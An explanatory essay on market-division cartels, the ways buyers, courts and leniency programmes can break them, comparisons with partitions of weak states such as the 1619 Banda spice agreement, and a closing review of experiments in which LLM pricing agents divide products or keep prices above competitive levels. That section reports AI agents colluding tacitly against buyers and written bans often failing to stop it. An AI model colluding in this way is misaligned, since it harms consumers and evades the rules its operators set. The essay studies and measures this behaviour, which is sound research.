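The data do not show clearly whether he was right. In one set of regressions, Haucap and colleagues found higher overcharges in markets with few buyers, which contradicts him. They found the opposite in simpler comparisons, and they base their conclusion on those. But the averages in these comparisons are inconsistent. The average overcharge was 475% in markets with 30 to 99 buyers and 270% in those with more. If these figures are right, the average for all markets above 30 buyers must lie between them, but the reported average is close to 150%, as it is for markets below 30 buyers.

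In theory, small buyers can protect themselves by pooling their orders. Suppose each of the two towns forms a cooperative that buys several months' supply under a single contract. A firm that invades the other town wins that town's whole contract before its rival can respond, and the price war starts only with the next contract. The critical discount factor is still 0.5, but it now applies to the time between contracts. If a firm's discount factor is 0.9 per month, it is 0.9^7 = 0.48 over seven months, so the division breaks down if contracts last seven months or longer.

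The cooperatives should also buy at the same time. With eight-month contracts and the same monthly discount factor, the division collapses if both towns invite bids in the same month but survives if they invite them four months apart, because the firm that loses its town can then retaliate four months sooner.

This works only if firms are impatient. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, the contracts would have to last 69 months, or nearly six years. The buyers also have to know their future needs and trust one another, since each will be tempted to leave the cooperative if a seller offers a private discount. Factories and hospitals that already know each other may manage this. People who buy a product once, like students preparing for an exam, have no later orders to pool and usually no time to organise.

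Splitting orders among several suppliers is easier for one buyer to do alone. Where firms have fixed prices, it makes secret discounts harder to detect. Stigler noted that the buyer has to weigh this against the savings from returning to the same supplier, such as not having to test the product again. Switching is cheaper when the products are alike and the orders are large, so large buyers also benefit more from this defence. Each further increase in switching hides less additional discounting.

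A buyer whose market is divided can't switch suppliers, because the other firms will not sell to him. He can still ask them for a quotation every time he buys and keep the answers. A series of refusals or absurdly high bids won't lower his price, but it may help an investigator. He needs to know who the other suppliers are and to buy often enough to notice a pattern, which is easier for a public purchasing office than for a household.

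### Bringing in goods or a new seller

Resale can undermine a division when the product is cheaper somewhere else. Suppose firms in a third town still compete and charge 20, and a trader can carry the product to the two cartel towns for 10 per unit. The cartel firms can then charge no more than about 30. At that price buyers take 70 units, and their loss falls from 2,400 to 750 per period, even if the trader never sells anything. Resale doesn't help buyers if the only other source is the other cartel town, where the price is also 60.

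To buy from another territory, buyers need a product that is easy to transport and a seller there who does not restrict resale. Someone also has to discover the price difference and pay for transport, which is rarely worthwhile for a single small purchase. Nobody can buy radiation treatment in another state and resell it in Florida. Patients can travel for treatment, but those who are seriously ill may be unable to. A bar course for another state would not teach Georgia law.

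Buyers may instead help a new firm enter. Even if the price in a town is 60, a new firm may stay out because it expects the existing firm to cut the price to 20 as soon as it enters. A long-term contract can protect the newcomer. Suppose setting up in the town costs 5,000, and the buyers promise to buy from the newcomer at 35. They buy 65 units per period, so the newcomer earns 65 × 15 = 975 per period and recovers its setup cost after slightly more than five periods, ignoring interest. Consumer surplus rises from 800 to about 2,110 per period.

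The buyers have to keep their promise to the newcomer when the existing firm makes its first counteroffer. If the existing firm cuts its price to 30, each buyer would like to leave the contract and let the others support the newcomer. If they all leave, the newcomer fails and the price goes back to 60. One large buyer doesn't have this problem, because he knows the newcomer will fail without his order. Scattered buyers need a contract that a court will enforce, or a public body that buys on their behalf. The existing firms may also bring the newcomer into the cartel, so the contract should fix the newcomer's price for as long as possible.

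Entering a market is easier for people who already work in it. As part of its agreement with prosecutors, Florida Cancer Specialists gave up the right to enforce non-compete clauses against current and former employees who opened or joined cancer practices in Southwest Florida while the agreement was in force. Its own doctors had the skills and local reputation to compete with it, and the clauses could have stopped them. Patients could not have negotiated this waiver for themselves. The Department's statement does not include the number of doctors who used it.

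### Suing for the overcharge

Private damages suits serve to deter cartels as well as compensate buyers, since a firm that expects to repay its gains has less reason to join one. Suppose buyers can recover exactly what a cartel overcharged them, but only a third of cartels have to pay. A firm that gains 1,600 then expects to repay about 533. US antitrust law lets successful plaintiffs claim three times their loss, which would raise the expected repayment to 1,600 and leave the firm with no expected gain.

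To recover his losses, a buyer has to discover the cartel, prove it, and show what the price would otherwise have been. He also needs receipts, so people who were priced out usually recover nothing. In one town, each of the forty remaining buyers loses 40 per period. After ten periods, each has lost 400, so none will bring a lawsuit alone if it costs 10,000, even though together they have overpaid 16,000. A class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone affected, can solve this problem if the law allows it and a lawyer will take the risk.

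The Georgia students' case shows that small buyers can sue, but that it can take years. They had signed up for the course to prepare for the 1985 exam, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in November 1990. The Court awarded them no money but sent the case back to the lower courts, which had ruled for the companies without a trial. BRG and HBJ had changed their arrangement in 1982 while settling another lawsuit, and no court had yet decided whether that meant they had abandoned the conspiracy before these students paid.

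In 2014 the European Union adopted a directive to make damages claims easier. Padilla and colleagues, who are consultants, expect such rules to lower overcharges without eliminating cartels. The damages a cartel would owe grow as it continues, so its members have more to lose if a quarrel exposes them. They may therefore lower the price to reduce the temptation to cheat. The consultants' model suggests that such rules often lead to more collusion, but at lower prices.

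Their argument does not work in the two towns, where a lower cartel price does not make the division more stable. It works better when firms set quantities, because they gain very little by cheating if the price is already close to the competitive level. Haucap and colleagues found no significant effect of the 2014 directive on overcharges, but their data end in 2017 and countries needed time to change their laws, so the test came too early to rule out an effect.

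Cartels often pay less than the harm they cause. Haucap and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Yuliya Bolotova and Connor, in which fines and private settlements together averaged 18.9% of the affected sales, with a median of 4.9%. The average overcharge was 27.8%.

### Rewarding the first to confess

A leniency programme waives or reduces punishment for a cartel member that reports the others. The United States introduced its modern programme in 1993, and the European Commission followed in 1996. Small buyers do not have to organise or prove anything for these programmes to work, because the evidence comes from inside the cartel.

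To see how leniency can break a division, suppose that both firms in the two-town example have a discount factor of 0.7. In each period, the authorities have a 10% chance of discovering the cartel. If they do, each firm pays a fine of 5,000 and the cartel ends. Nobody investigates a cartel once it is over.

1. If a firm keeps to the agreement, it earns 1,600 per period, less an expected fine of 500. Allowing for the chance of discovery and the discount factor, this is worth 1,100/(1 − 0.9 × 0.7), or about 2,970.
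2. If it invades and says nothing, it earns 3,200 once, less the expected fine of 500, which makes 2,700. It is better off respecting the boundary.
3. If it can invade and report the cartel in return for immunity, it keeps the whole 3,200. Now it is better off breaking the agreement.

A firm that even suspects its rival plans to confess has another reason to confess first, since the second to confess may have to pay. Padilla and colleagues call this a "race to the door".

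The programme can become too generous. The European Commission gives full immunity only to the first firm, but it can cut the fines of others that provide evidence by up to half. Suppose both firms could count on paying 2,500 instead of 5,000 after a discovery. Keeping to the agreement would then be worth about 3,650, more than the 3,200 from invading and reporting, and the division would be stable again. This is a concern in Europe, where over half of the fines imposed since 1998 have included a reduction for leniency. According to Padilla and colleagues, about three of the five members of an average cartel receive one.

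The fear of fines that makes firms confess may also lead them to charge less. In 2006 the Commission adopted new guidelines that raised its fines. Haucap and colleagues compared cartels in the EU with cartels elsewhere, before and after the change, and estimated that the new guidelines lowered overcharges in the EU by about 21 percentage points. They had to assume that overcharges would otherwise have followed the same trend in both places. The Commission also revised its leniency programme in 2006, so higher fines may not explain the whole drop.

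It is hard to test whether leniency works, because nobody can count hidden cartels. If authorities discover more cartels after introducing a programme, they may be getting better at finding them, or there may be more to find. Nathan Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) addresses this problem by looking at how discoveries change over time. If leniency helps to expose existing cartels, discoveries should rise soon after the programme begins. If it also discourages firms from forming new ones, discoveries should later fall below their original level, since fewer cartels are left to find.

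Miller applied this reasoning to two decades of American criminal cases and found both changes, with discoveries rising around the time of the 1993 reform and then falling below their earlier level. This is good evidence that leniency helped, though cartels may instead have learned to hide better, or prosecutors may have turned to fewer and larger cases. Padilla and colleagues cite the study as one of several that found leniency destabilises cartels.

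When a cartel member confesses, the overcharge stops, but buyers still have to sue to recover their money. The prospect of those suits can discourage a firm from confessing, because immunity from a fine does not by itself protect it from customers' lawsuits. Buyers who never learn that rivals had divided their market will not sue.

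## How far does dividing buyers resemble partitioning a weaker party?

Two great powers that partition a weaker country use force or threaten it. The firms that divided the buyers in the two towns do not, so those buyers can refuse to buy, look for another seller or go to court. In both cases, though, two rivals want something that a third party holds and would rather divide it than compete for it.

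### Why rivals would rather divide than fight

Both sides lose something in a war, so Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states do not settle beforehand and avoid the losses. In his example, two states can share 100 peacefully or fight for all of it, with an equal chance of winning and a loss of 20 each whatever the outcome. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each state, so both do better under any division that gives each more than 30, such as 50 and 50 or 65 and 35.

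A stronger state can demand more. With a 70% chance of winning, it expects 50 from a war and its rival expects 10, so its share can lie between 50 and 90. The range is still 40 wide, because its width equals what the two states together would lose by fighting. A more destructive war therefore leaves more room for a deal. Fearon assumes only that the states can divide the prize finely enough and that their leaders do not gamble for its own sake.

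This calculation leaves out the people who live on the land. Fearon notes that before the age of nationalism, princes often bought, sold and partitioned territory. He also mentions Mafia bosses who apparently avoided wars between their families by drawing lots for construction contracts, which is close to the paving firms' bid rotation.

States sometimes fight anyway, and Fearon gives two main reasons. One is that each state knows things about its own strength that the other does not. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 70 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. They could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a larger share.

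The other reason is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose the two states are equally strong today, but one will soon have a 90% chance of winning a war. War would then be worth 10 − 20 = −10 to the weaker state, so it would give up everything rather than fight. Its rival may promise not to exploit this, but because the promise isn't binding, the declining state may prefer to fight now, while war is still worth 30. Cartel members have a similar problem, which they solve, if at all, by threatening retaliation.

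### Losing the power to refuse

Modeling partition on a cartel is too optimistic because a cartel's buyers can refuse to buy. If the northern firm raised its price from 60 to 80, half of its 40 customers would leave and its profit would fall from 1,600 to 1,200. Buyers therefore limit the price even when they have no other seller. Except for those who need the product to survive, they end up no worse off than if it did not exist.

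An occupying power can take a harvest without anyone's consent and leave the inhabitants worse off than if it had never come. It may not even need the inhabitants, because if it wants the land it can bring in other people to work it, whereas a firm earns nothing without customers. The inhabitants may hide their crops, flee or revolt, which makes the territory more expensive to hold, but they risk their lives if they do.

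The cartel model also overstates the outside help available when states partition a weaker party. Courts can fine a cartel, compensate its victims and reward the first member to confess. They also stop firms from attacking each other's property. As Fearon points out, no agency above states can credibly threaten to punish them for using force. A great power that regrets a partition also has no court that could reward it for confessing.

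A partition may last no longer than a cartel, even though no court can break it up, because no higher authority stops one partner from seizing the other's share. Germany and the Soviet Union divided Poland in 1939, and in June 1941 Germany attacked the Soviet Union and took its part. Poles on both sides of the line gained nothing from this breach, whereas buyers gain at once when a cartel member cheats.

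### When the rivals really fight

When the firms in the two towns start a price war, the buyers gain more than the firms lose. In Fearon's example, the two states together lose 40 by going to war, and nobody gains it. The country they fight over may lose far more than either of them. A model based on price wars therefore overstates the harm that agreements between armed rivals do to the third party, since an agreement may spare it a war that would harm it more.

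Whether partition leaves a country's inhabitants better off depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a partition would do them 60 units of harm and a war fought on their land would do them 90. They would prefer partition to war. But if the two powers would otherwise have kept each other out without fighting, or competed for the country's trade, the partition only harms them. Powers that divide a country have an interest in claiming that they prevented a war, so an outsider should ask how likely that war was.

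The cartel model again understates a weak state's prospects when that state can ally with one of the rivals. The state's government can sign a treaty and offer harbours, troops or trade in return for protection. Scattered buyers seldom have anything comparable to offer. Their closest equivalent is a long-term contract with a new supplier, which they can rarely organise.

An alliance with a great power may not protect a weak state, however. Suppose the weak state's help would raise its ally's chance of winning a war from 50% to 70%. The ally could then demand between 50 and 90 out of a prize of 100, instead of between 30 and 70. It could use this stronger position to defend the weak state or to demand more in exchange for abandoning it.

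### The spice agreement of 1619

The Dutch and English East India Companies were traders with their own soldiers and warships, so one agreement between them could divide both a market and a people. They competed for the nutmeg and mace grown on the Banda Islands, seven small islands about 2,000 kilometres east of Java. *Armed Incidents and Unpaid Bills* (Loth 1995) reports that mace occasionally sold in Amsterdam for two or three hundred times its purchase price.

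The Banda islanders were sellers, so competition among merchants raised the price they received. Van Ittersum (2016), in *Debating Natural Law in the Banda Islands*, describes how they played Javanese merchants off against each other and at first treated the Dutch company as one more bidder. If the Dutch did not bring the rice and cloth the islanders needed, the islanders sold to somebody else. But they had largely stopped growing their own food, so they could not refuse to trade for long.

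In 1609 the Dutch landed troops and began building a fort on one of the islands. Islanders ambushed and killed the Dutch commander, and a decade of intermittent war followed. The Dutch made various villages sign contracts to sell only to them. *Treaties, Trade and Violence* describes a 1616 contract in which islanders promised to hand over all their nutmeg and not to trade with the Dutch company's European or Asian rivals.

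Opponents of the Dutch turned to the English. In December 1616 the people of Run, one of the smaller islands, placed themselves under King James I and promised the English company all their spices in perpetuity. They gave up much of the freedom they were trying to protect, and in return they got a small English force under Nathaniel Courthope, who waited through 1619 and 1620 for a relief fleet that never came.

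By then the two companies were capturing each other's ships, and their governments pressed them to settle. The king's ambassador at The Hague, Dudley Carleton, thought that the English could have got better terms. He nevertheless preferred an agreement to carrying on as before, which "would not but turn to the ruin of both", as he wrote in a letter summarised in British History Online's *East Indies, China and Japan*. This is Fearon's argument, more than three centuries early. The main terms, agreed in London in the summer of 1619, were as follows:

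- The English company would get one third of the spices from Banda and the neighbouring Spice Islands, and pay one third of the cost of the Dutch forts and garrisons there.
- The companies would share the pepper trade of Java equally.
- Each would supply ten warships, under a joint council with four members from each side.
- Each would keep the forts it already held, which in practice meant that the Dutch kept nearly all of them.
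- Both would try to hold prices down in Asia and keep them high in Europe.
- The agreement would last 20 years.

The agreement created a cartel against both the people who grew the spices and the Europeans who bought them. The English directors refused to hand out copies, as modern cartel members would, but British History Online shows that they were hiding the terms from the Portuguese, not from a court. King James ratified the agreement himself. Each company was subject to a higher authority, but that authority wanted the division and so did not protect the islanders.

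News of the agreement reached Asia in March 1620. In February 1621 the Dutch governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, arrived at Banda with sixteen warships and nearly a thousand soldiers. Van Ittersum finds that the English, now officially allies of the Dutch, did not dare to interfere or support the islanders. Coen had 48 island leaders executed and shipped nearly 800 of their relatives to Batavia, now Jakarta, as slaves. In the end, only about 1,000 of an estimated 15,000 inhabitants remained on the islands. The Dutch company divided the land into plots, leased them to Europeans, and imported slaves to work them.

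The agreement removed the islanders' only European ally when they most needed one, but it was probably not the main cause of the conquest. Loth cites a letter from 1614 in which the Dutch were already considering killing the leading islanders, driving out the rest and bringing in settlers. Dutch troops had attacked the largest island in 1618 and failed to scale its defences. Coen came with a stronger force and might well have succeeded even if the English had opposed him.

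The English later complained that they had lost goods worth about 7,000 reals, a Spanish silver coin, when the Dutch occupied the largest island. According to a Dutch report in British History Online, King James proposed that the Dutch keep two thirds of the goods and return one third, which was also the ratio for sharing spices.

The companies soon quarreled over money. In 1622, when the Dutch presented the bill for March and April, the English agent admitted that he had no money. Loth also quotes a Dutch official in Banda, who reported to Coen that he had put the expenses as high and the produce as low as he could. Like Ajinomoto in the lysine cartel, the Dutch kept the books and gained from falsifying them.

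The companies had tried to build trust by making their traders on the island of Ambon live in shared houses, as *From Competition to Conspiracy* describes. But in January 1623 the English president in Batavia ordered his merchants to withdraw from the Spice Islands. Soon afterwards, Dutch officials on Ambon accused English traders of plotting to seize the fort and executed ten of them. The agreement was supposed to last until 1639, but it had failed in the islands in under four years.

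One likely reason is that the shares did not match the companies' strength. Coen complained that the English had received a third of the spices although they could not claim a single grain of sand on the islands' beaches. A threat to resume fighting did little to restrain the Dutch, who had the forts and more ships. In 1619 the English company had warned the king that the clause on forts would eventually shut it out of the whole trade. The company had in effect promised to help pay for Dutch forts, and Loth concludes that the agreement strengthened the Dutch at English expense.

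If the firms in the two towns fell out, buyers would pay 20 again the next day. But the Bandanese could not return to their old position when the companies quarrelled, because most of them were dead, enslaved or in exile. The companies still tried to renew their alliance. A later version of the treaty, which British History Online tentatively dates to 1623, included a promise not to supply "the natives" with arms, so both companies evidently understood that a rival's weapons could help the people they were dividing.

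### Cartels of states and cartels of parties

The word "cartel" described agreements between armed opponents long before it described agreements between firms. It once meant the rules for a tournament or duel, and later a treaty between warring states about matters such as prisoners or the post. German speakers began to apply it to companies only from about 1880. In the early twentieth century, the socialist writer Karl Kautsky applied the business meaning to states. He thought the imperial powers might form a cartel and exploit the world together in peace, which he called ultra-imperialism.

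State cartel theory, set out by Holm Arno Leonhardt in a 2013 German study, is a more systematic attempt. It treats states, like firms, as independent rivals whose conflicts become damaging enough that they agree on rules. They then need organisations to monitor and enforce those rules, and the arrangement is stable as long as every member gains. Leonhardt expects cartels to develop into ever closer unions. Firms would eventually merge into a single company if competition law did not stop them, and states, which have no such law above them, could form a world state.

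Lenin had already made the main objection in his reply to Kautsky during the First World War. He argued that the powers divide the world according to their strength, but their strength grows at different rates, so any alliance between them is only a truce before the next war. Fearon's account of a declining state that fights now because it cannot trust its rival's promises is a more precise version of the same idea. The 1619 agreement also fits Lenin's argument better than Leonhardt's, since closer cooperation produced more quarrels. But states have kept many agreements for decades, so Lenin was wrong to rule out lasting cooperation. A theory based only on whether every member gains also explains little about outsiders like the Bandanese.

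Political parties may form cartels too. *Changing Models of Party Organization and Party Democracy* (Katz and Mair, 1995) argued that a new type of party, the cartel party, was emerging, and rejected the common view that parties were simply in decline. In *The Cartel Party Thesis* (2009), Katz and Mair restated their argument that established parties increasingly act like a cartel, using the state's resources to limit competition among themselves. For example, if every established party receives a public subsidy whether it wins or loses, losing does a party less harm, and each has less reason to fight hard for votes.

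Here the third party is the voters. Andeweg (2019) points out that other writers have neglected part of Katz and Mair's argument, which also describes a change in democracy itself. Citizens come to see it less as a way of controlling the state and more as a service the state provides. Voters are still much better off than a conquered people, and in some ways better off than buyers. They can stay at home or vote for a new party, and unlike the buyers in a divided town, they can choose between the existing parties at every election.

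The main criticism of the cartel party thesis is that nobody has clearly observed the mechanism said to link its causes to its effects. Parties may accept the same subsidies and adopt similar policies because they have colluded, or because they face the same voters and budget limits. Stigler's cartel members could look for customers who had changed sellers, but it is less clear how a party would break a political cartel or how the other parties would punish it.

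## Do AI agents divide markets when they are told only to make a profit?

Researchers can run the same small market many times with AI agents and see whether the agents divide it, which they can't do with a historical case like the division of the Banda Islands. Most of the agents in recent experiments are large language models, programs like those behind ChatGPT that are trained on huge amounts of text. A firm can instruct them in ordinary words. Most researchers have tested whether these agents keep prices high, but *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they divide products among themselves. A later version covers six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek.

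### Two products and two copies of one model

In each run, two copies of the same model managed two competing firms for 50 rounds. Each round, both copies chose how much to make of two products, A and B. The price of each product was 100 minus half the number of units of it that the two firms put on sale. In the main version, the first firm paid 40 to make a unit of A and 50 to make a unit of B, and the second firm had the opposite costs. In another version, every unit cost 50.

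The copies could not communicate and did not know when the game would end. Each saw the market prices and its own costs, sales, market shares and profits for the last 15 rounds. It also had two short files of plans and insights it had written for itself the round before. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention cooperating with the rival. But they also said that making little or none of a product might be justified, especially if it was expensive to make, which comes close to suggesting half of a market division.

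Lin and colleagues used two measures. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) measures market concentration as the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, so it is 0.5 for two equal firms (0.5² + 0.5²) and 1 for a monopoly. The consumer surplus ratio is the buyers' surplus in the experiment divided by their surplus under ordinary Cournot competition, in which firms set quantities without colluding. A ratio below 1 means buyers are worse off than under competition.

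In a representative run with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, each firm ended up as the only seller of one product, so the HHI was 1 for both products. The consumer surplus ratio was about 0.73. Lin and colleagues found that many of the six models divided the products, but only a few held back enough output to hurt buyers. They also report that firms never returned to a product they had left, although their appendix includes notes in which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered doing so.

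### How much of this is collusion?

Each firm kept the product it could make more cheaply, as an honest manager might. The experiment's costs and prices make it possible to roughly distinguish sensible specialisation from collusion.

1. Under ordinary competition, the cheaper firm makes 46.7 units of a product and the other makes 26.7. The price is 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 per round from the two products together.
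2. Suppose the cheaper firm made all 73.3 units of each product instead. Buyers would pay the same price, but each firm would earn 1,711, because nobody would be making units for 50 that the other could make for 40.
3. If each firm then cuts its output to 60, the price rises to 70 and each earns 30 × 60 = 1,800. Buyers lose a third of their surplus, which gives a ratio of 0.67.

Dividing the market raises each firm's profit by 356, of which 267 comes from lower costs and 89 from the higher price. Only the 89 comes at the buyers' expense. The ratio of 0.73 in the GPT-4.1 run corresponds to a steady price of about 69, so buyers in that run suffered over 80% of the harm a full monopoly would have done.

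An HHI of 1 is therefore weak evidence of collusion when costs differ. If the same two firms set prices instead of quantities, the lower-cost firm would charge just under 50 and sell to everyone. The HHI would still be 1, but buyers would have almost twice as much surplus as in the benchmark Lin and colleagues used.

The difference in costs also makes the division unusually stable. A firm that enters the other's market earns the most there by making 20 units, which lowers the price to 60 and earns it 200. The stability condition for permanent retaliation then gives a critical discount factor of 200/(200 + 1,800 − 1,444), or 0.36. The table shows the same calculation for smaller cost differences.

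| Cost of own product and of rival's | Profit under competition | Profit under division | Gain from invading | Critical discount factor | Share of the extra profit that comes from lower costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 50 | 1,444 | 1,800 | 200 | 0.36 | 75% |
| 49 and 50 | 1,134 | 1,301 | 300 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 50 and 50 | 1,111 | 1,250 | 313 | 0.69 | 0% |

When every unit costs 50, specialisation saves nothing, and neither firm has an obvious claim to either product. Lin and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 under these conditions five times at each of three levels of randomness, and again found significantly more concentration and less consumer surplus than under competition. The firms also divided the market in a run with costs of 49 and 50. Efficient specialisation therefore cannot explain everything they found, though it probably explains much of the main result.

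It is less clear why the firms stayed out of each other's products. Lin and colleagues believe that the models anticipated retaliation, and in one run GPT-4.1 did write in its notes to watch for "sudden retaliation". But in the same notes it treated the firm's total output as limited, probably because the instructions said that making more than 100 units would lose money. A firm that thinks its capacity is limited will use it for the better product even if it expects no retaliation. A more direct test would be to make one firm move into its rival's product and see how the rival responds, but Lin and colleagues do not report one.

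If real firms' agents divided products in this way without communicating, it would be tacit collusion, which US law generally does not punish.

### A second test, with a ban and with sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) reused this market to compare three sets of rules, with 90 runs under each. With no rules against collusion, they classed half of the runs as severe collusion. Adding a written ban on collusion to the agents' instructions did not reliably reduce it.

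Under the third set of rules, the agents could read a public list of violations and sanctions. One program checked the market results for signs of coordination, and another imposed the listed sanctions and kept a permanent log. Neither program changed the quantities the agents chose. Severe collusion fell to five of 90 runs (5.6%).

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues scored collusion by how specialised the firms and how concentrated the products had become, so some of what they called collusion may have been harmless specialisation. Their enforcement program also had complete and accurate data on a market with two firms, which a competition authority rarely has. The comparison between the ban and the sanctions is still informative, because both were tested in the same market and scored the same way.

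### The origin of the price experiments

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how profitable each price has been in each situation and updates it after every round. They learned to charge more than competing firms would, and to punish a rival's price cut before returning to the high price.

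Sara Fish and colleagues followed in 2024 with GPT-4, which needed no training for the task (described in detail in Garra 2026, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*). They ran two firms for 300 rounds, 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices were high with both sets. To test whether the agents' written plans affected prices, they restarted finished runs from an earlier round and replaced one agent's plans with text about avoiding a price war. That agent then charged more than it had the first time.

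Several later experiments use the same market. Each unit costs 1 to make, and the products differ slightly, so a firm that charges a little more than its rival keeps some of its customers. Two competing firms would each charge about 1.47, and a single owner of both would charge about 1.92.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model. They included a discount factor in each agent's instructions and ran each type of market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run. Two agents with a discount factor of 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, 22% above the competitive price, while two with a discount factor of zero settled at 1.47.

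When a patient agent faced an impatient one, the average price was 1.62, or 10% above the competitive level of 1.47. In theory, collusion should end altogether if one firm has no interest in the future. But even a firm that cares only about the current round will charge more than 1.47 if its rival does. In a typical run the patient agent charged about 1.65, and the most profitable reply to that price in a single round is about 1.55. Much of the remaining 10% can therefore arise without the impatient agent colluding.

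Limiting one agent's information had a similar effect. When only one of two patient agents could see the other's past prices, the average price fell to 1.58, because the better-informed agent saw that its rival's price never moved and undercut it. A difference in model size mattered much less. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and one with 14 billion reached almost the same price as two large models, but took more than twice as long. The larger model set the price early on, and the smaller one learned to follow.

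Keppo and colleagues also report that collusion weakens as the number of sellers grows. However, they compare every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price is lower when there are more sellers. The last column below uses the competitive price for the actual number of sellers.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Increase over 1.47 | Increase over the price in the third column |
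|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 36% | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 3% | 15% |

On this comparison, four sellers raised the price about as much as two did, and three sellers charged exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a stable price, but they did not compete as hard as the reported 3% suggests. The number of sellers probably matters, since four took almost three times as long to settle as two did, but it affects prices less than Keppo and colleagues conclude.

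They repeated part of the experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five times per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average. Differences between the agents again lowered the price, to 2.00 when one was impatient and 2.09 when one had less information, but it stayed above the monopoly level of 1.92. How robust collusion is to such differences may therefore depend on the model.

Fish and colleagues found high prices even when they told their agents to discount the future. The two studies may disagree less than they seem to, because Keppo and colleagues got competitive prices by telling both agents to ignore the future completely, which few companies would do.

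### Mixing models from different companies

Competing firms may well buy their pricing software from different suppliers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gave four competing firms the cheapest available models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek. It tested eleven combinations, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds. All the agents had the same instructions to maximize long-run profit.

With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The last column shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits the firms captured in some of these markets.

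| Models in the market | Average price | Share of the extra monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude only | 1.91 | 79% |
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 72% |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 24% |
| GPT only | 2.62 | −15% |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT firms earned less than competing firms would, but only because their high prices drove many buyers away, so the market would look competitive if judged by profits alone.

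Mixed markets were, on average, about as collusive as single-model markets, and which models were mixed seemed to matter more. Mixed markets with Gemini tended to capture more of the extra monopoly profit than the average of the single-model markets for the same models, while those with Claude but not Gemini tended to capture less. The results for individual pairs could be due to chance, because Lee compared many combinations. The evidence is stronger for the market with one firm per model, which was much more competitive than the average single-model market.

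These patterns may depend heavily on the models' opening prices. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50. Both groups lowered their prices for about 30 rounds and then almost stopped changing them. After that, a Gemini firm that had been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude firm 18% of the time. The firms mostly did not respond to price cuts with cuts of their own, whereas in the usual theory of cartels, the threat of a price war keeps prices high.

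In four of the 20 runs with Gemini alone, all four firms stayed at their opening price of 3.00. A firm that cut its price to 1.80 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 16 times as much in that round, yet the agents described their pricing as stable cooperation that no firm had a reason to leave. The firms had failed to find a much better price, although they looked like a disciplined cartel from outside.

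When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, the Gemini firms led prices up and charged an average of 1.85, while the DeepSeek firms charged 1.79. The DeepSeek firms won more customers, and each earned more than a Gemini firm. The difference was about 28% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. Punishing the price leaders would therefore penalize the firms that gained less.

Keppo and colleagues found a stronger effect when they mixed different kinds of program. A language model and a Q-learning program never settled, and prices ended 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 8% above it if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues suggest that regulators could encourage firms to use different pricing algorithms. But Lee found no general benefit from mixing language models. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found none when they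 mixed OpenAI, Google and xAI models in their market-division test.

These findings are compatible if prices settle only when every seller eventually stops changing its price. The Q-learner kept jumping between prices, and so did OpenAI's model in Lee's experiment. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 markets that included OpenAI's model, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. If this is right, a regulator who counts model suppliers will learn little about the risk of collusion, because two models from different companies may both keep a high price unchanged.

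### Telling the agents not to collude

The experiments disagree most sharply about whether a firm can prevent collusion with an instruction.

| Experiment | Models | Runs per condition | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keppo and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 5 | Price 57% above competition | Price 29% below competition |
| Garra | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7 | Price 17% above competition | Price 7% above competition |
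| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90 | Severe collusion in half the runs | No reliable improvement |

Under the ban, the two GPT-5-mini firms charged about 1.04 for a product that costs them 1, although either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price, even if the other did not. This seems very good for buyers, but sensible competitors would not price this way, and a company that wanted to make money would soon change the instruction. Two impatient agents charged almost as little without any ban, which suggests that the model had difficulty with the task.

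In Garra's experiment, the agents read a warning that the market was being monitored. Six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price, compared with all seven without the warning. Garra also tested different wording for the firm's ordinary instructions. The version used for the table ends by telling the agent not to undermine profitability. Another version encourages risky experiments and mentions that a lower price usually sells more. The warning reduced the first version's price from 1.73 to 1.58, while the second version produced an average price of 1.40 without any warning. The change in wording thus lowered the price more than the warning did, although seven runs are too few to be sure.

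The written ban may have failed in the division experiment because an agent can leave an unprofitable product without seeing this as collusion. The difference could also come from the wording or the models. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues have by far the largest sample, and their result is the most relevant to market allocation.

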